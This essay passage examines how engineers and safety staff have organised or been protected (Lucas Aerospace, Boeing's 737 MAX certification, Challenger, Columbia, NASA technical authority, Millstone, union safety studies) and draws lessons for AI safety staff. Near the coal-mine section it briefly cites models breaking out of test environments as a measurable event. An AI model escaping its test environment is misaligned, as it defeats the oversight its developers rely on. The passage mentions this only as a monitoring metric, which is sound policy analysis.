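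In November 1974, shop stewards at Lucas Aerospace met Tony Benn, the industry minister, to discuss whether the government might nationalise the company. It did not, but the meeting gave the stewards the idea of writing their own plan for the company. Their combine committee, which represented around 13,000 manual and office workers, published the plan in January 1976 (Lucas Aerospace Combine Shop Stewards Committee, 1976). The proposals included wind turbines and hybrid power packs, which staff could design and build with their existing skills. Employees elsewhere have since challenged what their companies make, as Google staff did over Project Maven, a Pentagon AI contract, but they have seldom offered such a detailed alternative.

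Lucas management refused to adopt the stewards' plan. A company in that position can argue that a useful, well-designed product may still find no buyers, and that the stewards would not have to cover the losses. The stewards had some bargaining power, and Phillips (1976), in *Uneasy Peace at Lucas*, warned that management's handling of the plan could endanger the coming pay talks. But no law obliged Lucas to negotiate over its products. MayDay Rooms, an archive that holds papers from the campaign, concludes that the Labour government and the unions could not put enough pressure on the company. Some of the combine's members later set up a centre for alternative technology.

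The company was already cutting jobs, and threatening to withhold labour does little to an employer that wants fewer workers. The combine may also have been less united than its size suggested. *The Redirection of Production*, a hostile account from the radical left, describes the plan as the work of draughtsmen, junior managers and leading stewards, and claims that manual workers showed much less interest because they were more worried about unemployment. The writers had a political point to make, but safety researchers could meet the same lack of interest if they asked colleagues in sales or product engineering to risk a strike over model design.

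AI researchers have more bargaining power than the Lucas stewards did, but they could still use the same method. Researchers who object to a looped transformer could propose a design whose reasoning stays readable and estimate how much performance it would lose. Managers might refuse that as well, but they would have to explain why the extra performance was worth losing readable reasoning.

### The Boeing engineers' strike, 2000

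Boeing's engineers had the strongest organisation of the four groups. They founded their association in 1944, and it later became the Society of Professional Engineering Employees in Aerospace, or SPEEA. For decades its relations with the company were mostly cordial. Tensions grew after Boeing merged with its competitor McDonnell Douglas in 1997, according to *SPEEA Union (Society of Professional Engineering Employees in Aerospace)* (Rieder, 2000). In 1999 SPEEA joined the AFL-CIO, the main US federation of unions.

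On 9 February 2000, about 17,000 Boeing engineers and technicians went on strike. They wanted better pay and benefits, but many also told Braham (*Prideless In Seattle*, 2000) that managers no longer respected their skills. Jones (*Boeing technical workers strike US aerospace giant*, 2000) pointed out that these employees had to sign off on work before production could continue. Boeing could not easily find replacements qualified to do that. The World Socialist Web Site (2000), which took the workers' side, reported that Boeing delivered only 27 of the 42 jets due in February and three in March before the strike ended.

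AFL-CIO leaders told Boeing that they would support the strikers for as long as necessary. Soon afterwards, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *White-collar Boeing strike sends message* (2000), the company dropped its plans to cut health and life insurance and offered general pay rises and a bonus of up to $2,500. Members accepted the offer by more than 70% after 40 days on strike. One engineer told CBS News that he had lost $7,500 but thought it was "worth every penny".

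SPEEA's director said the union and the company would now deal with each other on the basis of "power and respect". The union had shown it could stop deliveries over pay and benefits, but its members had much less success when some of them saw problems in a new aircraft.

### How Boeing's engineers approved the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new aircraft design before an airline can fly it. It doesn't have enough staff to check everything, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees act on its behalf. At Boeing these engineers, called authorized representatives, inspected and tested parts of the design and decided whether those parts met the FAA's rules. The FAA was supposed to review the riskier parts of their work before issuing a certificate. Regulators in other countries delegate work in a similar way, partly because the manufacturer's engineers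 know the aircraft best.

In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks for the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, and four months later it certified the aircraft. These figures come from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

The Boeing 737 MAX had new flight-control software, MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically and relied on a single sensor. In June 2016 some Boeing engineers asked what would happen if the sensor gave a false reading, and whether pilots could cope if the software kept activating. Their colleagues largely dismissed these concerns or did not deal with them adequately. In October 2018 and March 2019 two MAX aircraft crashed after MCAS acted on false readings, killing 346 people.

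In November 2016 Boeing surveyed the employees who did the FAA's work, and more than 520 took part. Among the authorized representatives who responded, 39% believed that they had experienced "undue pressure", four-fifths of them more than once. They mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and the confusion of serving as both the FAA's representative and Boeing's technical expert.

Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told the committee that 97% of those surveyed understood how to report undue pressure and that competition never took priority over safety. Boeing's chief engineer said the company trained managers how to treat the representatives and that the FAA had audited and accepted its response. But knowing how to report pressure doesn't stop a manager from applying it. According to Claims Journal (2020), the FAA sent Boeing letters of investigation about possible undue pressure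 in June 2019 and March 2020.

The committee's staff also found that some representatives raised safety problems inside Boeing but did not tell the FAA, because no rule required them to. The representatives could approve or reject parts of a design, which is more authority than most AI safety staff have. But Boeing paid them and controlled their workload, and their warnings could go no further than their managers. An AI developer that gave its safety staff formal sign-off authority but changed nothing else could expect similar problems. NASA, by contrast, has engineers with technical authority who do not report to project managers.

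### What SPEEA could bargain over

SPEEA had signed six-year contracts in February 2016, nine months before the survey. Fortune (2016) reported that the contract vote ensured stability while Boeing introduced its new versions of the 737 and 777. American unions usually agree not to strike while a contract is in force, so SPEEA probably had little leverage during the last year of certification.

Boeing had to bargain over hours and discipline, so SPEEA could have sought limits on the representatives' workload, or arbitration for anyone who believed a manager had punished them for withholding approval. But the launch date and the choice of a single sensor for MCAS were product decisions, which Boeing almost certainly had no duty to negotiate. The FAA decided how many tasks to delegate, and a union contract with Boeing could not change that.

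The people best placed to give a warning may also be outside the union. Edward Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that built the MAX, urged the head of the 737 programme in June 2018 to stop the production line because exhausted employees were skipping procedures. Pierson told the committee that when he said the military would stop in such conditions, his superior replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization". Boeing kept increasing production, and Pierson retired early. As a senior manager, he would probably have had no right to union protection, however strong SPEEA was. The committee found no evidence that the factory's problems caused the crashes, and Muilenburg said that Boeing later added quality checks.

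SPEEA came close to another strike in 2026. In August its members rejected Boeing's contract offer, although the company said it included their largest pay rise in 40 years. *Boeing Tech Workers Reject Contract* (Brooks, 2026) reported complaints that schedules took priority over safety and that managers overruled engineers. The members had good leverage because a strike would have further delayed certification of two aircraft already years late, according to The Straits Times' *Boeing engineers, technical workers reject contract offer*.

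They approved a better offer that autumn. American Machinist's *Boeing Averts a Strike by Engineers, Techs* lists an immediate 10% rise, further annual increases, new rules on home working and limits on overtime for the professional unit. The overtime limits could also help with safety, since the representatives had named heavy workloads as a source of pressure. SPEEA said it would have to address the wider loss of trust in Boeing's leaders through joint committees and discussions with management.

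### Conditions behind the successes

Even the partial successes depended on an outside ally with some power of its own. Congress could replace the May-Johnson bill, California's legislature could investigate BART, and the AFL-CIO could help the Boeing strikers hold out. The Lucas stewards also had supporters in government, but those supporters did not make the company act. AI staff would need to ask what a sympathetic politician or professional society could do, and whether it would help the staff themselves as well as their cause.

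Engineers and scientists who organise also need a legal means of obliging the other side to respond. The atomic scientists had a bill that needed votes to pass, the BART engineers had a lawsuit, and SPEEA had a contract to renew. In the MAX case, the law required the FAA's approval, but the engineers who knew about the problems had no duty to tell the FAA. A right to report directly to the regulator, with protection for those who used it, might have done more for safety than another strike over pay.

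Scarce skills give employees leverage only while the employer still needs them. Boeing could not deliver aircraft without its engineers' signatures in 2000, whereas Lucas wanted to cut jobs. By June 1945 the Manhattan Project had most of what it needed from the Chicago scientists. The BART engineers were right about the trains, but BART evidently thought it could open without the engineers' help.

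These are four famous disputes, so they cannot show how often organising works, but they do suggest that timing is the condition staff can influence most. SPEEA won its concessions when its contracts were up for renewal, and the atomic scientists won theirs while Congress was still considering a bill. Franck's committee had nine days to write its report and less than two months before the first bomb fell. Safety staff at an AI developer who want the right to object would do better to negotiate it before a training run begins, because the company may need very little more from them by the week of the launch.

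## Case histories: safety posts and bodies protected from management

The Boeing engineers who approved parts of the 737 MAX had formal authority, but Boeing paid them and controlled their workload. After losing two space shuttles, NASA gave some engineers funding and managers from outside the projects they check. Regulators and legislators have required other protections at nuclear plants, hospitals and ordinary employers.

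### Challenger, 1986

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the sections of each booster, and hot gas had leaked past some of them on earlier flights. The engineers feared that cold would make the rubber too stiff to seal in time. The O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C) on the coldest earlier launch, and forecasters now expected air temperatures of about 26°F (-3°C).

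The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed the conference call in which Thiokol, the booster contractor, advised delaying the launch. George Hardy, an official at the NASA centre that managed the boosters, said he was "appalled" by the advice but would not launch against it. Thiokol's staff left the call to talk among themselves, and two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued again for a delay. A senior vice president, Jerry Mason, then asked the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers, including Lund, reversed the company's advice. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

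The evidence that night was incomplete. Gas had also leaked on a launch at 75 degrees, and Boisjoly admitted that he couldn't quantify his concern. Lund and Mason remembered a rational discussion that ended in a judgment call. But a contractor normally had to show that its rocket was ready to fly, and Lund testified that he and his colleagues had instead ended up trying to prove that it would fail. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position "to accommodate a major customer".

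Thiokol effectively had a veto, since Hardy would not have gone ahead without its agreement, but only the company's managers could use it, and the engineers had no way around them. The NASA officials on the call didn't tell the launch director about the engineers' objections, and he later said he would not have launched below 53 degrees if he had known.

NASA's own safety staff had no part in the decision. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that nobody had thought to invite them to the call. At two of the agency's centres, safety offices answered to the managers whose work they checked. Safety work was also badly understaffed. The chief engineer, who was responsible for safety across NASA, had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. Nobody noticed that the O-rings in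 these joints had given trouble on one of the first nine flights and on more than half of the next 16. Making the safety offices more independent would not have been enough to reveal this pattern without someone to examine the data.

### Columbia, 2003

NASA created a safety office at its headquarters in July 1986, but safety staff elsewhere in the agency still depended on funding from the programmes they checked. In February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing seven more astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch.

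The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) described how each programme "bought" safety services from NASA's centres, so the programme's budget affected how much checking it received. One official at the Johnson Space Center advised the shuttle programme's manager on safety and also ran a safety review of the programme for headquarters, so he was assessing his own work. Government auditors criticised the funding arrangement in 1990, but NASA kept it. In 2002 a task force proposed that an independent safety office hold one of three "keys" needed for a launch.

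While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for images of the area damaged by the foam strike, and managers refused. As with Challenger, managers expected the engineers who were worried to prove that there was a danger, this time without the images that could have settled the question. Safety staff attended the relevant meetings but said little.

The board recommended an independent technical authority, a group of engineers outside project management who would have to consent before a project could depart from a safety requirement. The authority would set the technical standards, decide which events counted as anomalies and verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would pay for it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

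The board's main model was the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, whose director serves for at least eight years. By 2003 the Navy had run reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without an accident. It also trained its staff relentlessly, so that record wasn't due to its structure alone. The board also cited the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that independently checks rockets for the US Air Force. The launches it checked had an estimated failure rate of 2.9%, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches, but the two groups may have differed in other ways.

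The board considered a separate safety department insufficient. It found that NASA's system safety engineers were too cut off from mainstream engineering to influence designs. This is also the main objection that AI developers make to separate safety teams. In the Navy's programme, the engineers who owned the technical requirements were also responsible for safety. They worked closely on the design but did not answer to the manager responsible for the deadline.

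### How technical authority works at NASA

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board predicted that the changes it proposed would be "internally resisted", but NASA adopted a version of them. NASA (2013) traces both technical authority and the protection of dissent to the board's report. According to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, the authority passes from the Administrator, who runs the agency, through officials such as the chief engineer to named individuals. These individuals are not funded by the programme or project they check.

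Suppose a project manager wants to fly a valve that has failed a required test, and the engineer with technical authority refuses to waive the requirement. The dispute rises through both of their chains of command until someone resolves it. If nobody else can, the Administrator decides.

The separation is incomplete. NASA's *Technical Authority Process* sometimes requires the project manager to agree to the engineer's appointment. The engineer can sometimes also serve as the project's systems engineering manager, as long as nobody reviews their own work. Engineers who hold both jobs may struggle to keep them separate, much as Boeing's representatives did.

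Staff without technical authority can use the formal dissent procedure, which NASA called "dissenting opinion" until 2020. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQ’s* explains that the person must think the disagreement is important enough for higher management to review and must ask for it to be recorded. An engineer who only objects in a meeting has not started the procedure.

NASA's new arrangements were tested in 2006, when its chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because they were still worried about foam. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They accepted his decision because the crew could shelter in the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. The flight ended safely. Unlike in 1986, the person who approved the launch knew who objected and why, but a technical authority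 still could not stop a launch that the Administrator wanted.

In 2024 NASA brought Boeing's Starliner capsule back from the space station without its two astronauts, although Boeing thought they could safely return in it. Bill Nelson, then NASA's Administrator, mentioned Challenger and Columbia when he announced the decision. NASA has since classed the test flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk*. Even if NASA's decision about the return was cautious, its checks had not prevented a dangerous flight.

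### Has the NASA reform lasted?

NASA's formal technical authority structure has lasted about two decades. NASA's *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018) records a decision, made after a review, to keep the funding independent. In a follow-up plan, NASA (2018) told officials to define a minimum core of independently funded posts and look for both gaps and possible surpluses. A minimum protects the core posts from cuts, but managers could also use it to justify cutting the posts above it.

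The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel has been watching the reform from outside. Congress created this panel of experts after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, and it reports to both Congress and NASA (*ASAP Annual Report for 2024*, 2025). In its next report, the panel wrote that technical authority needs independence from cost and schedule pressure, consistent standards, adequate resources and sustained support from leaders. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics, the panel worried about the effect of staff losses, budget uncertainty and changes of leadership on NASA's oversight of its commercial partners. NASA said its Administrator, Jared Isaacman, welcomed the report.

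NASA cut its workforce by more than 20% in 2025, and the cuts are affecting many projects, according to *NASA* (2026), an assessment by GAO, Congress's audit office. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* reports that the agency will have its smallest staff since 1960. Funding an engineering post separately does little good if the people who could do the job have left.

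The panel's history is also a reason for caution. It was already independent at the time of the Challenger accident, but the Challenger commission found no sign that it had examined the design of the booster joints. Its remit was too wide for its members to look at everything.

### Millstone: an overseer imposed by the regulator

By the spring of 1996, Northeast Utilities had shut all three reactors at its Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2017) writes that safety problems had built up because workers feared retaliation if they reported them. NEAC, a state advisory council on nuclear energy, criticised both the company and the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), for failing to respond promptly and properly to employees' concerns.

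Millstone already had an employee concerns programme, which let staff report problems outside the normal chain of management. A review described by the NRC (1996) blamed the programme's continuing difficulties mainly on the working environment and management failures. In October 1996 the NRC issued its *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight*. Before restarting any reactor, the company had to submit a plan for handling safety concerns and protecting the people who raised them, and hire an outside organisation to oversee the plan.

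According to the NRC, the overseer's staff could have no previous direct involvement with Millstone, and the NRC had to approve their qualifications and plan. The staff audited how the company investigated complaints of retaliation and surveyed its employees. They sent their findings to the company and the NRC at the same time, so managers could not soften or delay them. The company proposed Little Harbor Consultants as the overseer, and the NRC accepted. The NRC recorded about a dozen meetings between Little Harbor, the company and its own staff, all near the plant and open to the public.

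The NRC, unlike Little Harbor, could keep a reactor shut. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that repair costs and lost revenue nearly bankrupted the owner. Managers therefore had a strong reason to satisfy both Little Harbor and the NRC. The NRC also fined the company $2.1 million, then a record, but the shutdown cost it far more.

The NRC allowed one reactor to restart in 1998 on condition that Little Harbor stayed (NRC, 1999). Early the next year, Commissioner Diaz agreed that the company had kept up its improvement for seven months with little help from the consultants (Diaz, 1999, *Commissioner Diaz' Comments on SECY-99-010*). A second reactor restarted that May, and the third never reopened.

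In 2021 a senior executive at Dominion Energy, Millstone's current owner, said that the plant still had an employee concerns programme, as every nuclear plant does, and that staff could also go directly to the NRC. The Day's *Millstone's 2020 safety performance reviewed by Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2021) quotes him as saying that employees were not afraid to come forward. That would be a change, but the programme doesn't prove it, because Millstone also had one before the crisis.

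An AI developer could appoint an outside assessor on similar terms, with access to staff as well as models and a right to send findings elsewhere. Nuclear whistleblower law mostly helps an employee after her employer has punished her, whereas an overseer who surveys staff may discover that people are afraid before anyone files a claim. The assessor would still need to send its findings to someone who can act on them.

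### Differing professional opinions at the NRC

An NRC employee who thinks the agency has made a mistake can submit a "differing professional opinion", a written challenge to an established position on a matter such as reactor safety. A panel reviews the challenge. Its members did not work on the original decision, and the employee can suggest candidates for one of the seats. A senior manager then decides, and the employee can appeal to a higher official.

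In 2013 Michael Peck, who had been the NRC's senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used the procedure to argue that its reactors should be shut down until the owner showed that important equipment could survive an earthquake on a newly discovered fault nearby. The panel disagreed, and the NRC rejected his appeal in 2014.

Peck's managers had to give him a reasoned technical answer, which many AI safety researchers would value. The panel may have been right about the earthquake risk, so his case doesn't show that the procedure failed. But the NRC's managers chose the reviewers and made the final decision, so the procedure does more to ensure that dissenting arguments are answered than that they are judged independently. It also depends on employees being willing to put their names to a challenge that their superiors will probably reject.

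### The organised medical staff

American hospitals have something much closer to a professional section. To receive payments from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, a hospital must have an "organized medical staff", made up of the doctors, and sometimes other clinicians, who may treat patients there. Many of them aren't employed by the hospital. Federal rules make the medical staff responsible for the quality of patients' care and accountable to the hospital's board.

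A hospital's medical staff writes its own bylaws, which the board must approve, and normally elects a chief of staff and other officers. Its members check applicants' qualifications and recommend which procedures each doctor may perform. They review colleagues' cases and can recommend that the board restrict or end a doctor's right to practise at the hospital. These powers concern individual doctors. The medical staff can object if the board closes a ward or buys a scanner, but it generally has no veto.

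The board can also challenge the staff's self-government. In 2012 the board of Avera Marshall, a hospital in Minnesota, replaced the bylaws over the medical staff's objections. Two years later the state's supreme court ruled that the medical staff could sue and that the bylaws were an enforceable contract. Courts in some other states have refused to treat bylaws as contracts. AI safety staff who set up a section would be better protected if the company agreed in writing that neither side can change the charter alone.

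Colleagues can abuse the power to judge one another. In Astoria, Oregon, the surgeon Timothy Patrick turned down a partnership at a local clinic and opened a competing practice. Doctors from the clinic then took part in proceedings to remove him from the staff of the town's only hospital. He sued them for trying to eliminate a competitor and won before a jury. The US Supreme Court ruled for him in *Patrick v. Burget* (1988).

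Peer reviewers can also be too lenient. In 2002 federal agents raided Redding Medical Center in California over allegations that two doctors had performed unnecessary heart procedures on many patients. Other doctors had raised doubts for years, but the hospital had not reviewed the two men's work effectively, and heart surgery was very profitable for it. The doctors denied wrongdoing and prosecutors did not bring criminal charges, but the hospital's owner paid hundreds of millions of dollars to settle claims. Safety researchers who reviewed each other's work could likewise be too lenient with friends or too harsh on rivals for the same computing power. Reviewers from outside the company would reduce this risk, although the company would have to trust them with its secrets.

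### Germany's safety specialists

German law protects the judgment of individual experts. Under the Occupational Safety Act of 1973, employers must appoint company doctors and workplace safety specialists, and must not instruct them on how to apply their expertise. Employers must also provide the staff, rooms and equipment these experts need, and must not disadvantage them for doing their work.

If a safety specialist thinks a machine needs a guard and the site manager refuses, she can take the proposal to the employer or, in a company, to the responsible member of its top management. If they refuse too, they must give her their reasons in writing and send a copy to the works council. This may embarrass an employer whose reasons are weak, but the employer still doesn't have to buy the guard.

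The employer also needs the works council's consent to appoint or remove a safety specialist on its staff, or to change her duties. If the council refuses, a conciliation board can settle the dispute. In 1988 the Federal Labour Court held that this protection also covers dismissal, so an employer could not dismiss a company doctor over his work in that role unless the works council had agreed to his removal.

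Employers can avoid much of this by hiring an outside firm, because the works council then has only a right to give its views. How well consent works also depends on the council's members, who may agree to remove a demanding specialist if they care more about bonuses than about safety.

### Data protection officers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer, who advises on the law and monitors whether the organisation follows it. As with German safety specialists, the employer may not tell the officer how to carry out these tasks and must provide the necessary resources. The officer reports to the highest level of management.

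EU law forbids an employer to dismiss or penalise a data protection officer for doing the job, but it doesn't require a works council to consent to a dismissal. In Germany, an employer legally required to appoint an officer can generally dismiss them only for a reason serious enough to justify dismissal without notice. The EU's Court of Justice accepted this extra protection in 2022, as long as an employer can still remove an officer who is unqualified or does the job badly.

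The court also ruled in 2023 that officers may not have another role in which they decide why and how the organisation uses personal data. This seems stricter than NASA's rule, under which an engineer with technical authority can sometimes help manage the project. A developer that copied the European rule could not let the person who plans a training run also certify that it is safe.

Data protection officers are the regulator's point of contact and must cooperate with it. They cannot ban a risky use of data themselves, but the regulator can.

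| Arrangement | Who appoints and removes | Who pays | Reports to | What it can stop | Who outside management can learn of its findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA technical authority | Officials outside the project, sometimes with the project manager's agreement | NASA, outside the project's budget | A separate chain up to the Administrator | A departure from a requirement, unless a superior overrules it | Mainly outside reviewers such as the safety panel |
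| Millstone overseer | The company proposed it and the NRC approved it | The company | The company and the NRC | Nothing itself, but the NRC could keep the reactors shut | The NRC, and the public through open meetings |
| Hospital medical staff | Doctors elect officers; the board appoints members on their advice | Usually the hospital, often with members' dues | The hospital's board | Nothing finally; it recommends limits on doctors and the board decides | Licensing authorities, for serious sanctions; most reviews are confidential |
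| German safety specialist | The employer, with the works council's consent | The employer | The head of the site, then top management | Nothing | The works council |
| EU data protection officer | The employer, with limits on dismissal | The employer | Top management | Nothing itself, but the regulator can ban a use of data | The regulator |

### What keeps these arrangements in place

Most of these bodies cannot stop anything for long unless a more powerful institution backs them. Millstone's managers had to take Little Harbor seriously because the NRC controlled the restart. A hospital that abolished its medical staff could lose its Medicare payments, which few American hospitals can do without. German authorities can order an employer to appoint safety specialists, and EU regulators can fine a company up to 2% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the rules on data protection officers.

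NASA's technical authority rests mainly on the agency's own policies, which its leaders can rewrite. However, Congress controls the agency's budget and receives the safety panel's reports, and NASA staff remember the Challenger accident in 1986 and the Columbia accident in 2003. Such memories are a weaker guarantee than a statute, since NASA began funding its safety engineers separately only after the second accident.

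No US regulator can keep an AI model off the market until its developer has satisfied an independent safety body. European law requires developers with enough staff in Germany to appoint safety specialists, and many to appoint data protection officers, but these posts concern workplace health and personal data and give no one authority over the risk that a model could help someone make a weapon.

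Developers could still create a technical authority voluntarily, and large ones could make it harder to ignore by writing it into the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires them to follow. If the framework required the consent of an engineer outside the product team for a release, staff could report managers who bypassed her. The company could later remove the rule, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. Staff, customers and legislators would then have a chance to object, though none of them could force the company to restore the rule.

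## Statistical studies and field experiments on worker voice and safety

Investigators study shuttle accidents and nuclear shutdowns because they are rare and serious, but people have little reason to write about a safety body that prevents harm. Case histories therefore can't show how much difference staff representation usually makes. Researchers have tried to measure this by comparing hundreds or thousands of workplaces, mostly mines and factories, where the workers who speak up about a danger are also the ones it threatens.

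### Unions in American coal mines

Unions seem to have saved lives in underground coal mines. Morantz (2013), in *Coal Mine Safety*, compared injury rates per hour worked at union and non-union mines across the United States from 1993 to 2010. She used quarterly records on 2,645 mines and a regression that adjusted for each mine's size, age, productivity, location and past safety record.

| Type of injury | Estimated difference at union mines |
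|---|---|
| Non-traumatic injuries, such as those caused by repeated movements | 35% more |
| All reported injuries | 15% more |
| Traumatic injuries, such as fractures, burns and amputations | 24% fewer |
| Deaths | 65% fewer |

The estimate for deaths is imprecise because there were only 353 in the whole period, 75 of them at union mines. The true reduction in deaths could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 83%, compared with 14% to 32% for traumatic injuries.

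The United Mine Workers' safety committees at individual mines carried out their own inspections and accompanied government inspectors on theirs. Under a national contract, the committees could also close a dangerous section of a mine. OpenAI's Superalignment team had no power to stop any work.

Morantz found that among the largest quarter of mines, traumatic injuries were 30% lower in unionized mines than in non-union ones. She found no reliable reduction among the smaller half, and suggests that a union in a small mine may struggle to keep a safety committee active.

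The advantage also took a long time to appear. Studies of the 1970s and 1980s had found no benefit from unions, and some had found more injuries at union mines. From 1993 to 1998 the reduction in traumatic injuries was only 8%, which could easily have been chance, but afterwards it exceeded 30%. Morantz thinks the union most likely needed years to train enough people to use their rights well. A union official told her it could take a generation. Safety staff at an AI developer would have to learn much faster, because the developer may release a new model every few months.

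The study's main weakness is that unions were not assigned to mines at random. Morantz had no mine-level data on the miners' age, experience or pay, any of which could affect accidents. She also compared 164 mines with themselves before and after they gained or lost a union. In this comparison, traumatic injuries were only 10% lower with a union, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, though deaths were still 62% lower. She puts little weight on these results because more than half of the mines went through a major disruption, such as a change of owner or a collapse in production, around the time they gained or lost the union.

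Other biases probably make the benefit look smaller than it is. Most researchers who have studied this think dangerous workplaces are more likely to unionise. If so, a union mine with an average accident record may have had a worse one before it unionised.

### Why a safer workplace can report more injuries

Official injury figures depend on how many people get hurt and how many injuries get reported. A non-union miner with a sore back may keep quiet because she fears for her job, while a union miner has someone to help her file a claim. Some unions may also encourage exaggerated claims. Amputations and deaths are difficult to hide, so figures for them are much harder to distort.

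In a hypothetical example, two mines each employ 1,000 people. In one year, the non-union mine has 10 serious injuries and 100 minor ones, while the union mine has 8 serious injuries and 80 minor ones. Staff at both mines report every serious injury, but they report only half of the minor ones at the non-union mine, compared with 90% at the union mine. The union mine therefore has a third more reports (80 compared with 60), even though it has 20% fewer injuries.

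Morantz could test this explanation because she had several measures of injury. If union miners report more of their injuries, a union mine should look worst on the injuries that are easiest to overlook and best on those nobody can hide, and her results follow this order.

An AI developer that gives its staff a better way to raise concerns should expect more reports of failed tests and near misses, at least at first. Managers could mistake the rise for a sign that the company has become more dangerous or that the new channel attracts complainers. Staff could make the opposite mistake of treating every rise as a success, when more capable models may also be causing more problems. To tell whether problems or just reports of them have increased, the developer needs at least one measure that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report, such as automatic logs of models breaking out of test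 environments.

### Safety committees in British factories

For years, British policymakers and unions relied on a single study for the claim that union safety committees halve injuries. In *Unions, Safety Committees and Workplace Injuries*, Reilly, Paci and Holl (1995) used a 1990 national survey covering workplace injuries and arrangements for managing safety. Across 432 private manufacturing sites, they estimated 10.6 injuries per 1,000 employees where managers handled safety without consulting anyone, and 5.7 fewer where there was a joint committee and unions chose all of its employee members.

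The government's Health and Safety Commission cited the study in its policy papers, and the TUC, the federation of British unions, also cites it as evidence in *The Union Effect*. But the original result was less favourable to unions than these citations suggest, because committees with no union-chosen members had almost as large a reduction, at 4.9 fewer injuries per 1,000.

Nichols, Walters and Tasiran (2004), in *The Relation between Arrangements for Health and Safety and Injury Rates*, tried to reproduce the study from the same survey but couldn't. They estimated 5.1 injuries per 1,000 where managers acted alone and 4.5 where unions chose the committee's employee members, a difference that could have been due to chance. They blamed the original model, which used 42 variables to explain injuries at 432 sites. It divided safety arrangements into eight types, one of which occurred at just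 13 sites. With groups this small, moving a few sites from one category to another can change the result.

When Nichols and colleagues combined all the joint arrangements into one group, they estimated 2.9 injuries per 1,000 with some form of worker involvement and 3.4 without, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. A similar analysis of a 1998 survey also found only a small, unreliable difference.

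They identified another problem with cause and effect. In 1990 only workplaces with a union had the legal right to call for a safety committee, and a bad accident record might itself lead staff to join a union. When they corrected for this statistically in the 1998 data, the estimated gap became large, at 26 injuries per 1,000 with joint arrangements and 36 without. They concluded only that companies should not leave safety to management alone.

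In *Trade unions and industrial injury in Great Britain*, Litwin (2000) used the 1998 survey to argue that unions tend to organize accident-prone workplaces and then reduce injuries there. That would explain why unions look harmful in simple comparisons, although Nichols and colleagues objected that he had used unconventional statistics on a fraction of the possible cases.

Three years after their critical paper, Tasiran, Nichols and Walters reanalysed the original data with better statistical techniques and took a more positive view of unions. In *Trade unions, institutional mediation and industrial safety* (2007), they concluded that committees with union input were preferable to those without it. They may be right, but a result that changes this much with the method is a poor basis for choosing one kind of committee over the other. It therefore offers little help to AI staff deciding whether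 a union or the whole workforce should choose a safety council's members.

### A randomised trial in Bangladesh

*Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (Boudreau, 2024) reports a randomised trial on safety committees in Bangladesh's clothing industry. Randomisation avoids the bias that can arise when workplaces choose whether to have a committee. After the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed in 2013 and killed 1,134 workers, the government required factories to have safety committees with equal numbers of workers and managers. Factory owners resisted the rule, which they saw as a step towards collective bargaining, and the government did little to enforce it.

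A group of 29 foreign clothing companies, including Walmart and Gap, decided to enforce the law on their suppliers. The programme couldn't start in every factory at once, so Boudreau chose at random which would go first. The trial covered 84 factories employing nearly 92,000 people. Of these factories, 41 started the programme immediately and 43 waited until the trial ended. All 84 already had a committee, at least on paper.

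In the first group, the buyers trained four members of each committee for two days and approved a plan of meetings, risk assessments and other required activities. They then monitored each factory closely for six months. A factory that repeatedly failed to send evidence could lose all 29 companies as customers.

The committees became more active, and safety improved a little. The factories gained 0.16 standard deviations on an index based mainly on physical conditions and on how much workers and managers knew about safety. That would move a typical factory from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. In the 62 factories with usable clinic records, the share of workers seeking medical care fell by 15% to 16%. But recorded injuries in the factories' official registers rose slightly because staff recorded more minor ones, as in the coal mines.

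Boudreau found no loss of wages, jobs or productivity. The productivity estimates were mostly positive but uncertain, and she could rule out a fall of more than about 3%. This should somewhat reassure employers who expect a safety committee to slow production badly, although productivity is easier to measure in sewing shirts than in developing AI models.

Well-managed factories accounted for most of the improvement. Badly managed ones did not become safer, and their workers reported lower job satisfaction. Committees seem to help by telling managers about problems such as blocked fire exits, which someone must then be able to fix. Boudreau found more evidence that the committees improved communication than that they increased workers' bargaining power.

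The trial cannot separate the effect of the committees from the effect of the buyers' pressure behind them. Perhaps the same buyers could have improved safety by sending their monitors directly to the managers. When Boudreau's team returned a few months after the intensive monitoring ended, the factories that had received it still scored higher on the safety index, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. The trial also provides no evidence about disasters like Rana Plaza, because nobody died at any of the factories during it.

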